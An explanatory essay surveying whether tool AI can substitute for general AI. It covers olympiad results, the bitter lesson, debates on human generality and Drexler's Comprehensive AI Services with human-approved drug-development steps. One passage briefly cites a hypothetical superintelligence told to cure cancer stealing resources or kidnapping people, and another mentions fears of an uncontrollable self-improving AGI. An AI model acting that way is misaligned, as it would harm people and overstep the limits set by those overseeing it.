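A gold medal required about 360 points, so o3 scored high enough for gold, while o1-ioi finished in the middle of the field. During training, o3 had also developed its own way to check answers that were hard to verify. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

This is weaker evidence for generality than it may seem. The specialist was a general model with extra training, so both systems depended on a general model. OpenAI had also given o3 more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from breadth. Specialising did help at the time, raising o1's rating from 1673 to 2214, but the advantage disappeared when the next general model arrived.

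Specialised systems built on newer general models have since done very well again. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) adds a search procedure designed for contests to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The combined system reached the gold-medal standard at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a later specialist that scored 535.4 at IOI 2026, above the best human contestant's 498.27, although it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful processors.

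The researchers built this specialist from Nemotron-3-Ultra, NVIDIA's own general model, which they trained on contest problems with step-by-step solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2. During the contest, the system generated at least 200 programs for each problem, submitted ten of them, and used the scores to improve the next batch, for five rounds.

The teacher, GLM-5.2, still outscored the specialist when each had a single attempt at the 2025 problems, earning 66.0% of the points to the specialist's 59.4%. Before the extra training that made it the specialist, Nemotron-3-Ultra earned 45.5%. The specialist used heavy search to get its 2026 score, and the researchers did not report a score for GLM-5.2 with the same search.

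Specialising helped small models most. Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time, improved from 21.7% to 48.5% on the 2025 problems, beating the unspecialised Ultra, which uses 55 billion. A small, narrow tool can therefore beat a much larger general model in its own field, given a good enough teacher. But a better starting model needed much less training. When both learned from the same teacher, Ultra reached 50.7% after one pass through about 478,000 examples, while Nano reached 48.5% after three passes through 1.2 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning.

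The nearest example of a coding system with no general model behind it is probably AlphaCode, which DeepMind built in 2022 and trained on source code and contest problems. It could try up to a million programs per problem and did about as well as an average contestant. But AlphaCode is small by present standards, so its results are a poor guide to what developers could now achieve by training on code alone.

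### Mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must prove their answers. Specialised systems were ahead of general models at first. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved four of the six problems with help from a separate geometry program. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. General models were still behind the following spring, when the best of them could solve two of six problems on a similar American contest, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

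Even AlphaProof relied partly on a general model. It combined a language model with the learning method from DeepMind's chess and Go programs, and it needed many problems stated in Lean to practise on. *The Age of Proofs is over* explains that DeepMind got these by having Gemini translate a large collection of mathematical statements. People translated the olympiad problems by hand.

In 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model was not specific to the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. Google DeepMind's model was slightly specialised, because the company had given it a selection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems.

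ByteDance Seed (2025), a research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, entered a specialised Lean prover in the same olympiad. It scored 30, a silver-medal result, and brought its total to five of the six problems when the team let it search for longer afterwards. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests, found that the general models available to the public at the time did much worse, with none reaching 40%, or 17 points. Two general models that their developers had not yet released scored higher than the specialised prover.

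AlphaProof's four problems in 2024 are hard to compare with the general models' five in 2025 because the two sets of problems differed in difficulty. For this reason, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* warns against reading much into the totals.

By 2026 general models were getting full marks on maths Olympiad problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model wrote four proofs for each problem without any tools. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 proofs correct, and human experts graded one proof per problem and gave each full marks. Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, also scored 42 out of 42.

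A specialised prover could at most tie at this olympiad. It would still have the advantage that a computer can check a Lean proof, whereas a person has to check a proof in ordinary language and may miss a mistake.

### Where specialists still lead

In some fields, such as weather forecasting, general models have still not caught up with specialised systems in 2026. Neither ECMWF nor NOAA uses a language model to compute its global forecasts. A chatbot asked about tomorrow's weather normally looks up a forecast that a specialised system has already made. This is probably largely because the state of the atmosphere is represented as a grid of millions of numbers, and training on even a vast amount of text does little to help a model predict how those numbers will change.

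The answer is less clear in biology. In one test in Anthropic's system card, a model ranks mutated versions of a protein by how well they work and is scored on how closely its ranking matches laboratory measurements. A score of 100% means a perfect match, and 0% means no relationship. Claude Opus 5 scored 47.7%, up from 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic compared Opus 5 only with its own general models, so we don't know whether a specialised protein model would have done better.

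In another of Anthropic's tests, the model designs new proteins without tools. Part of the score depends on how reliable each protein's predicted shape is estimated to be, which is the kind of estimate AlphaFold produces. If general models become good at protein design, people may still want a specialised program to check the models' designs.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs designed to imitate how experts think. The lesson is bitter because researchers like to build their own understanding into their systems, and this has tended not to help in the long run.

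The defeat of o1-ioi looks like a case of this, since more training replaced a procedure that engineers had carefully designed. But human design is still useful. Ficek and colleagues designed their five-round procedure by hand, and on the 2025 problems it raised their main model's average score from 343.9 after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. Much of the procedure's power comes from generating and testing large numbers of programs, the sort of search that Sutton favoured. The changes they made especially for the 2026 contest mattered much less. Without them, the system averaged 521.72 on the same problems, about 14 points lower.

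Sutton's bitter lesson is about where a system's ability comes from, so it is not an argument for general AI, though people sometimes take it as one. A system can use huge amounts of data and computation to learn a single job. GraphCast replaced physicists' equations with patterns learned from decades of weather data, and it forecasts only weather. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson on these grounds. They expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

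In practice, though, larger language models often become more general, because they need more data. The internet has far more text across all subjects than on any one, so a company that keeps enlarging its language model will soon be training it on every subject. A general model can also serve many kinds of customer, which helps to pay for a very expensive training run. These pressures are weaker for other kinds of model. Go programs generate their own practice data, and a weather model is unlikely to improve from training on unrelated text.

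### Which tools can developers train alone?

Developers can train a tool without a general model when the tool turns one kind of measurement into another and they have plenty of records, or a good simulator, to train it on. The systems for proteins, weather and mammograms fit this description, and those for driving mostly do.

Tools that take requests in ordinary language now depend on general models. A coding assistant has a narrow subject, but the requests it receives can involve almost anything, such as tax law, hospital rotas or football scores, and it has to infer what the user left out. The same is true of tools for legal research or customer service.

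This dependence may be invisible in the finished product. A company could sell a small program that only writes Python and runs on a laptop, with no general model inside it. But the company may have pruned it from a general model, or trained it on examples that a general model wrote. A country that banned general models could keep using such a program, but it might struggle to build a better one.

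This dependence may not be necessary. Nobody has proved that developers couldn't train an excellent coding tool on narrower data, with the right components in the right order. They have little reason to try while general models are available, so the lack of successful examples is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

A general-purpose model is also much less than an AGI. GPT-5 fell well short of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet developers could already make strong coding tools from models of that generation. The best language-based tools therefore needed general-purpose models first, but not AGI. It is harder to say how long that will remain true. At IOI 2025, a better general model improved results more than a great deal of extra specialised training did, so developers who want better tools have good reason to keep improving their general models.

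## Is human intelligence general?

People can learn a huge range of things that evolution never prepared them for, but there are some things they can't learn, at least without machines. Most people who argue about whether human intelligence is general accept both facts. They disagree about what "general" should mean, and so about whether people are general enough to make up for the narrowness of their tools.

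### Faster than a falcon

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people have general intelligence. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles deep. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Evolution did not select our ancestors for flying or deep diving. Few of them faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so whatever lets people design aircraft must be a much broader ability to solve problems.

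Yudkowsky and Soares judge a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it already knows. In their example, Alice and Beth have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and to her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, avoid traffic, and perhaps design the streets of another town. People seem to be better than mice at Beth's kind of learning, though nobody knows exactly how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality.

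They also accept that generality comes in degrees and that people fall short of the maximum. IBM's Deep Blue could play only chess. The method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was more general because it could also learn chess and Atari video games, but it couldn't go to the shop and buy milk. People are far more general than either, but they can't learn to play chess under the time limits of a game as well as the best programs do.

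In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a more theoretical argument. Yann LeCun had just dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with simple rules and unlimited memory, and a universal one can carry out any computation. Hassabis wrote that brains are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. The physicist David Deutsch makes a related claim about understanding, that people are "universal explainers".

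This argument is weaker than it may seem. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it can't learn to translate Portuguese until someone gives it a suitable program. A person with a pencil and enough paper and patience could work through any program by hand, but that doesn't mean they would know which program to write.

Hassabis's other argument is closer to the one about the falcon and the whale. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

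Both arguments count what people achieve with tools, but it is hard to say which tools should count. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. Counting this would make every possible machine ability a human ability. It seems fair to count an aircraft, because engineers designed it and understand why it flies. Counting a neural network that people trained but can't explain is more doubtful.

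A submarine is also the work of many people over several generations, and no individual could have built one from nothing. The examples of the falcon and the whale are therefore better evidence about how general humanity is than about how general any one person is.

### The case that people are specialists

LeCun thinks human intelligence seems general only to humans. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, expand on this view and describe two common arguments for human generality. One appeals to the range of things an average educated adult can do, such as planning, abstract thinking and handling objects. The other appeals to people's ability to specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both arguments are circular, because they define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it.

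Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier than playing chess, but engineers found it much easier to build a machine that plays chess. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that our sense of what is difficult reflects our evolutionary history more than the tasks themselves. They add that many animals have abilities that people lack, such as navigating by echolocation.

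Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen loses to the best programs, and writing a program that can beat him is no longer very difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore think he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. LeCun says in the podcast that this is because people have neither the memory nor the speed to search through large numbers of possible moves.

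Generality concerns how many things someone can learn, and Carlsen could also have studied law or learned to sail. His losses only measure how well people play chess compared with what is possible. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compare Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him when he was world champion. They argue that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had done a lot of work on it.

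The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can specialise very well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved for. Yet people learn to do calculus and land aircraft, which nobody evolved to do. One could reply that these skills reuse older ones, such as language and spatial reasoning, but then the range is so wide that "specialised" means very little.

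The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss. If every test of generality consists of things people do, people will always pass and may never notice what the tests leave out. Goldfeder and colleagues write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots." LeCun has tried to avoid this problem by counting the things a brain could not do, including those no one has thought of.

### LeCun's count

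Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. In his interview on the AI Podcast, Yann LeCun supposes that each fibre is either on or off. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, is then a function that assigns "yes" or "no" to every possible pattern of signals. We can count these functions by starting with eyes that have only a few fibres.

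| Fibres | Possible patterns | Possible yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

Each extra fibre doubles the number of patterns and squares the number of functions.

LeCun compares this with what a brain could store. If a brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, a complete description of the brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. Two brains with the same description would compute the same function, so brains of this size can represent at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different functions. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible functions has more than 300,000, so the brain can represent almost none of them. It couldn't represent every function of even 52 fibres, since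 2^52 is about 4.5 × 10^15, which is already more than 3.2 × 10^15.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical machine. A machine with M bits of memory can represent at most 2^M functions, so it would need 2^1,000,000 bits to represent every function of a million fibres. Physics limits how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold, and Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe would have roughly 10^80 bits, enough to represent every function of about 265 fibres.

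LeCun's count therefore shows that neither people nor any AGI can be universal. It doesn't show whether people are broader than other animals or programs, because a person, a mouse and a chess engine can each represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. It also measures storage rather than learning, and by that measure a rack of hard disks holding more than 400 terabytes could represent more functions than a person.

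Almost all of the functions that a brain can't represent are patternless and useless, like most of the possible rules for diagnosing an illness from 20 questions. The upper limit on how many functions a brain can represent still leaves room for a great many with short descriptions. Fewer than 2^(10^15) functions can be described in less than 10^15 bits, and the brain's upper limit is far above that number.

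LeCun has a better argument for specialisation, which does not depend on the count. He imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that connects each fibre to the wrong place in the brain, in a fixed but random arrangement. All the information would still arrive, but neurons in the visual part of the brain connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in a scene would now arrive far apart. He is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

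Storing the random arrangement would take only about 2.3 megabytes, so the brain has plenty of room for it. If LeCun is right, the way evolution wired the brain prevents it from learning some fairly simple things that it could store. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning from anatomy is plausible.

The example counts less clearly against the generality of a whole person. Fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points of a scene tend to switch on and off together, so engineers could in principle record the signals, work out which fibres belong side by side, and build a second device to put the signals back in order. People would then have solved the problem through engineering, as they did with flight, even though the visual system itself had failed to adapt.

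LeCun responds to such arguments by saying that people can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. His example is a gas, whose temperature and pressure we can measure even though we know almost nothing about how its individual molecules move. We call the energy in that unknown motion heat. LeCun thinks the motion may contain strong patterns that people aren't wired to perceive. There may be such patterns, but people aren't wired to perceive radio waves either, and they discovered those with theory and instruments. The possibility of hidden patterns is a reason to be modest, but it is hard to treat as evidence that human intelligence is narrow.

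### Universal, general and human-level

*Universal Intelligence* offers a way to define generality without starting from people. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An "agent" is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. An "environment" is whatever the agent has to deal with, and it gives the agent rewards for doing well.

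One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one is right only 18% of the time, and guessing two is right 81% of the time. An agent that keeps count of the results and adjusts its guesses will do well with either pair of coins, so it has a more general ability than an agent that always guesses one.

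Legg and Hutter's measure extends this idea to every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
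- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

We multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, then add up the results. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

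The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think intelligence involves preferring simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth is 58. Both answers fit the data, but the test's designers count 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

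The measure helps to separate three ideas that the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis runs together:

- *Universal* intelligence is the top of this scale. Hutter described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. No computer could run it exactly, and even AIXI would not do best in every single environment, only on the weighted average.
- *General* intelligence is a matter of degree. The wider the range of environments in which an agent does well, the more general it is, and there is no natural point at which it becomes "general".
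- *Human-level* intelligence is a region somewhere along the scale. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, place AGI there, at about the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as an unreachable goal for AI, but the definition can be useful as a scale even if nothing reaches the top of it. On this scale, LeCun is right that people aren't universal, and Hassabis can still be right that they are very general.

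Nobody can calculate the score, because there is no method for finding the shortest program that describes an environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes this to the halting problem (no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop). The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that someone could choose a language that makes almost the whole score depend on any one environment they like. In a language with a one-bit instruction for chess, Deep Blue might score as more intelligent than any person.

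Researchers have therefore looked for computable substitutes. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tests language models on continuing sequences. One example begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and the rule is to go clockwise round the Mediterranean. Each item's difficulty is an estimate of the number of bits needed to state the rule, given the start of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. Nobody has to test the items on people first, so the scale can include problems that no person or current model can solve. Twelve language models did steadily worse as estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

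This partly answers the objection that generality always means human generality. But the test covers only one family of problems, and Hernández-Orallo uses a language model to estimate how many bits each rule takes. That model learned from human writing, so rules familiar to people will count as simple.

### An intelligence with no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that there is a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are very many kinds of goals and environments, and they see no neutral way to weigh them against one another. Suppose someone lists every type of task, weights each one, and calculates that a system's general intelligence is 3.56. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights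 and get a very different number. The trouble over programming languages suggests that mathematics alone won't settle which weights to use.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistic called *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to this work. But *g* describes how people differ from one another, so it can't measure how broad human intelligence is. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, compares it to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that doesn't explain how cars move. The same correlations may not hold in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can beat the average person on IQ tests without having all the practical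 abilities we would expect in a person with that score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities and weaknesses that we don't expect to find together. For example, an image classifier may recognise thousands of kinds of object but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often treat such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, an error that might look just as ridiculous to a mind that isn't fooled by them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

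Recent evidence supports their view that AI's abilities are uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single attempt. The paper also estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

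If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each of those 16 attempts, it would get all of them right only 61% of the time. The actual figures are much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and the 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. They made only 11 errors on the other three questions combined, although the task was essentially the same.

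Different kinds of questions were also difficult for people and models. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models did the reverse. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for the models. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People and models weren't given identical sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

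The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. They also removed any question that fewer than three of four people could answer, yet the human volunteers still answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' scores for a single attempt. When one candidate question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four volunteers named a real treaty. The models made a similar mistake with well-known riddles, sometimes giving the textbook answer after someone had changed the crucial detail.

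Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that these profiles don't fit neatly on one scale, but some comparisons are easy. If one mind can do everything another can and more, it is broader however we weight the abilities. Deep Blue could play chess better than people but could do nothing else, so people are broader unless chess gets nearly all the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Comparing a person with a language model of 2026 is much harder, because each can do many things the other can't.

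### The claim that AI is already general

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego answer yes. Their standard is breadth across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with real depth in each. In an account for the university by Erika Johnson, Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

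Chen and colleagues think it unfair to expect a generally intelligent machine to avoid all errors or master every field, since no person does either. They also don't require the machine to work like a human brain or have a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, for which they can point to an experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. They thought the best models had reached the first two tiers. Progress on the third has been rapid since then. Genewein and colleagues mention, among other results, an AI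 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a major open problem about the advantages of quantum computers.

In one of several replies, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake high test scores for flexibility in the real world. A model can score well because its developers trained it on similar problems, and a program can pass for human by exploiting its judges' habits. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the pigeons succeeded with new photographs, but this did not mean they could reason flexibly about people.

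Some of the evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues give is now out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks, but Genewein and colleagues report that AI has since translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current systems don't meet Legg and Hutter's definition, which they treat as the original standard. That definition sets no minimum score, so it can be used to rank systems but not to show that one of them isn't general.

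Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that we know how language models work, at least in outline. They are trained to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for people. This argument seems to prove too much, because it implies that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day fully explained how the brain produces behaviour. Knowing that a model learned to predict text also doesn't explain why it can find a correct proof that nobody had written before.

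The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though the two can differ. Goldfeder and colleagues think language alone is not enough, and cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, and list continual learning among the models' weaknesses.

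That weakness is probably the best reason to doubt the conclusion. Chen and colleagues make a good case that models can do as wide a range of things as an individual person can, but Yudkowsky and Soares's test was how much a mind can learn. A new employee who knows little in the first week may be very good at the job a year later. A model that starts each conversation from the same point has no comparable way to improve, though it may know far more to begin with.

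### What each meaning would imply

If "general" means universal, no person or machine will ever be general. Tool AI would then come before AGI only because AGI would never come, and that wouldn't tell us whether tool AI is sufficient.

If general intelligence means the ability to carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, then people with simple tools have it, and so do laptops. But practical limits would still determine which tasks people could do, because a calculation that takes a million years is no use to a patient who is ill now.

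If "general" means able to learn a wide range of things, people are the most general animals we know of, and much more general than AlphaFold or a chess engine. In this sense, people might supply the breadth that their tools lack. This meaning also allows for a machine that can learn a wider range of things than people can, or the same range much faster.

If "general" means human-level, people are general by definition, and whether tool AI can be developed before AGI depends on how closely a machine has to match people to count as AGI. By Chen and colleagues' standard, AGI already exists, so it is too late for a society to stop before reaching it, although AlphaFold and many other useful narrow systems did come first. By stricter standards that require learning on the job, stopping before AGI may still be possible.

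If there is no single scale, where people and machines are weak matters more than which is more general. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people and machines often have different weaknesses, so a person can count the mugs while a model checks the logic. A shared weakness would be harder to notice, and language models may have quite a few of ours because they learned largely from human writing.

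## Can people with narrow tools do the work of a general machine?

People with narrow tools could probably do much of what an AGI could do, though more slowly, and they would need general-purpose models for some of the work. The argument that they could do nearly all of it has four steps:

1. People can learn to work in any field that matters to them.
2. Narrow systems can supply the speed and skill that people lack in a particular field.
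3. People can work out which systems to build, what to ask of them and how to combine the results.
4. Therefore, people and narrow systems together can do what an AGI would do.

People who make this argument tend to leave the third step unstated, and it is the one that critics mostly attack.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks we can get most conceivable benefits from "domain expert" AI, his term for narrow systems. His example of general intelligence is an average person, who can learn to work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter. He was still urging a turn to narrow AI in an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

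Karl von Wendt goes further in the essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, arguing that people working with a network of specialised AIs "could achieve almost anything", from new technologies to cures for most diseases. He concedes that an AGI able to improve itself could do more, and that building all the specialised systems might be harder and more expensive. He still prefers the specialised systems because he expects such an AGI to be uncontrollable.

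A reader commenting on the essay compares AGI to stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell but are especially likely to cause cancer. An adult body has about 150 million specialised cells for every stem cell. The analogy also counts against von Wendt's argument, since every specialised cell descends from an unspecialised one, much as the best coding tools are now built from general models.

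In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre says we can get a great deal from narrow systems guided by general ones that are neither superintelligent nor very autonomous. The general systems would then supply some of the breadth that people with only narrow tools would have to supply themselves.

### Comprehensive AI services

The most detailed proposal for getting general abilities without a general agent is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which the engineer Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler contrasts services with an AGI agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

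Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service receives a text, returns it in another language, and is finished. He thinks the best possible translator would know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because texts can be about any of these. But its task would still be bounded, and using that knowledge for anything else would only waste computation. A service can therefore have very broad knowledge even if its task is narrow, so it need not be a narrow system like AlphaFold. Some services may also be agents, such as the software that drives a car.

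Developing new services is itself a service. Someone describes what they need, and development systems interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, then build and test one. They monitor how it performs and use the results to improve it. Drexler separates the ability to learn from the skills that learning produces, so a finished translation system doesn't need the ability to train other translation systems.

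If a customer brings a task that no existing service can do, the development services make one that can, so the whole collection is general although no single service is. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says that the word "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" "does the work of the G in AGI". In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after the arrival of large language models, he again treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

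Drexler's argument differs from the four-step one in where the generality comes from. He expected AI research to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but expected machines to automate nearly all of it eventually. People would then choose the goals and approve the important steps, while the collection of AI services supplied most of the breadth. Under a definition of AGI that requires the ability to learn new tasks, a complete set of these services would be an AGI spread over many programs. The full title of his report includes the words "as General Intelligence". Drexler therefore gives much stronger reasons to think that people could do without a general *agent* than that they could do without general machine capability.

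### Developing a drug

Drexler applies his model to medical research. An early draft of Nate Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* raises the concern that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replies that nobody has to hand over "cure cancer" as a single task. Medical research consists of many different jobs, and the law already requires human approval for several of them.

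He doesn't work through a particular drug, but we can divide up the work along the lines he suggests:

| Step | What the services do | What people decide before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a target | Search the literature and patient data, and rank proteins that may drive the disease | Which disease to work on, which protein to pursue, and how much to spend |
| 2. Find its shape | Predict the protein's structure, with a confidence score for each part | Whether the prediction is reliable at the place the drug should bind |
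| 3. Design molecules | Propose candidates and estimate how tightly each will bind | Which candidates to make |
| 4. Test in cells | Plan the chemistry, run laboratory robots and analyse the results | Whether any candidate justifies testing on animals |
| 5. Test in animals | Predict safe doses and look for signs of harm | Whether to allow a trial in people |
| 6. Test in patients | Match volunteers to the trial and watch for side effects | Whether to take part (each volunteer), and whether to stop early (a safety board) |
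| 7. Seek approval | Draft the application and check it against the data | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks (the regulator) |
| 8. Treat patients | Look for rare side effects in medical records | Whether to use the drug (each doctor and patient) |

None of these services needs the goal of curing the disease. The structure predictor would do the same job for a weedkiller.

Suppose the team reaches step 3 and finds that existing programs can't estimate binding for the unusual type of molecule it wants to use. It asks the development systems for a new service. They gather existing measurements, train a predictor, test it on held-out molecules, and report its accuracy. The chemists decide whether it is accurate enough. If there are too few measurements to train on, the development systems have the same problem a human developer would, and someone has to pay for more experiments.

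Narrow systems already do steps 2 and 3 well. Searching the literature and drafting an application require ordinary language, so the best tools for both now depend on general-purpose models. The development systems would probably need a general-purpose model too, since they have to interpret requests from any field. In a society that banned general models, people would have to do much more of this work themselves.

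### People as the slowest step

The table contains at least eight human decisions, and a fast machine would have to wait for each of them. Aguirre says of control in general that a system that has to keep coming back for feedback "runs at your speed", while an autonomous one could run at 50 times human speed.

Suppose a project would take a person 50 days. A machine that works 50 times as fast would finish in one day without interruptions. If it has to stop five times and wait a day for each answer from a person, it takes six days, which is only about eight times as fast as the person. Once most of the time is spent waiting for people, a faster machine hardly helps. A machine 1,000 times as fast as the person would do its own share of the work in little more than an hour, but the project would still take just over five days.

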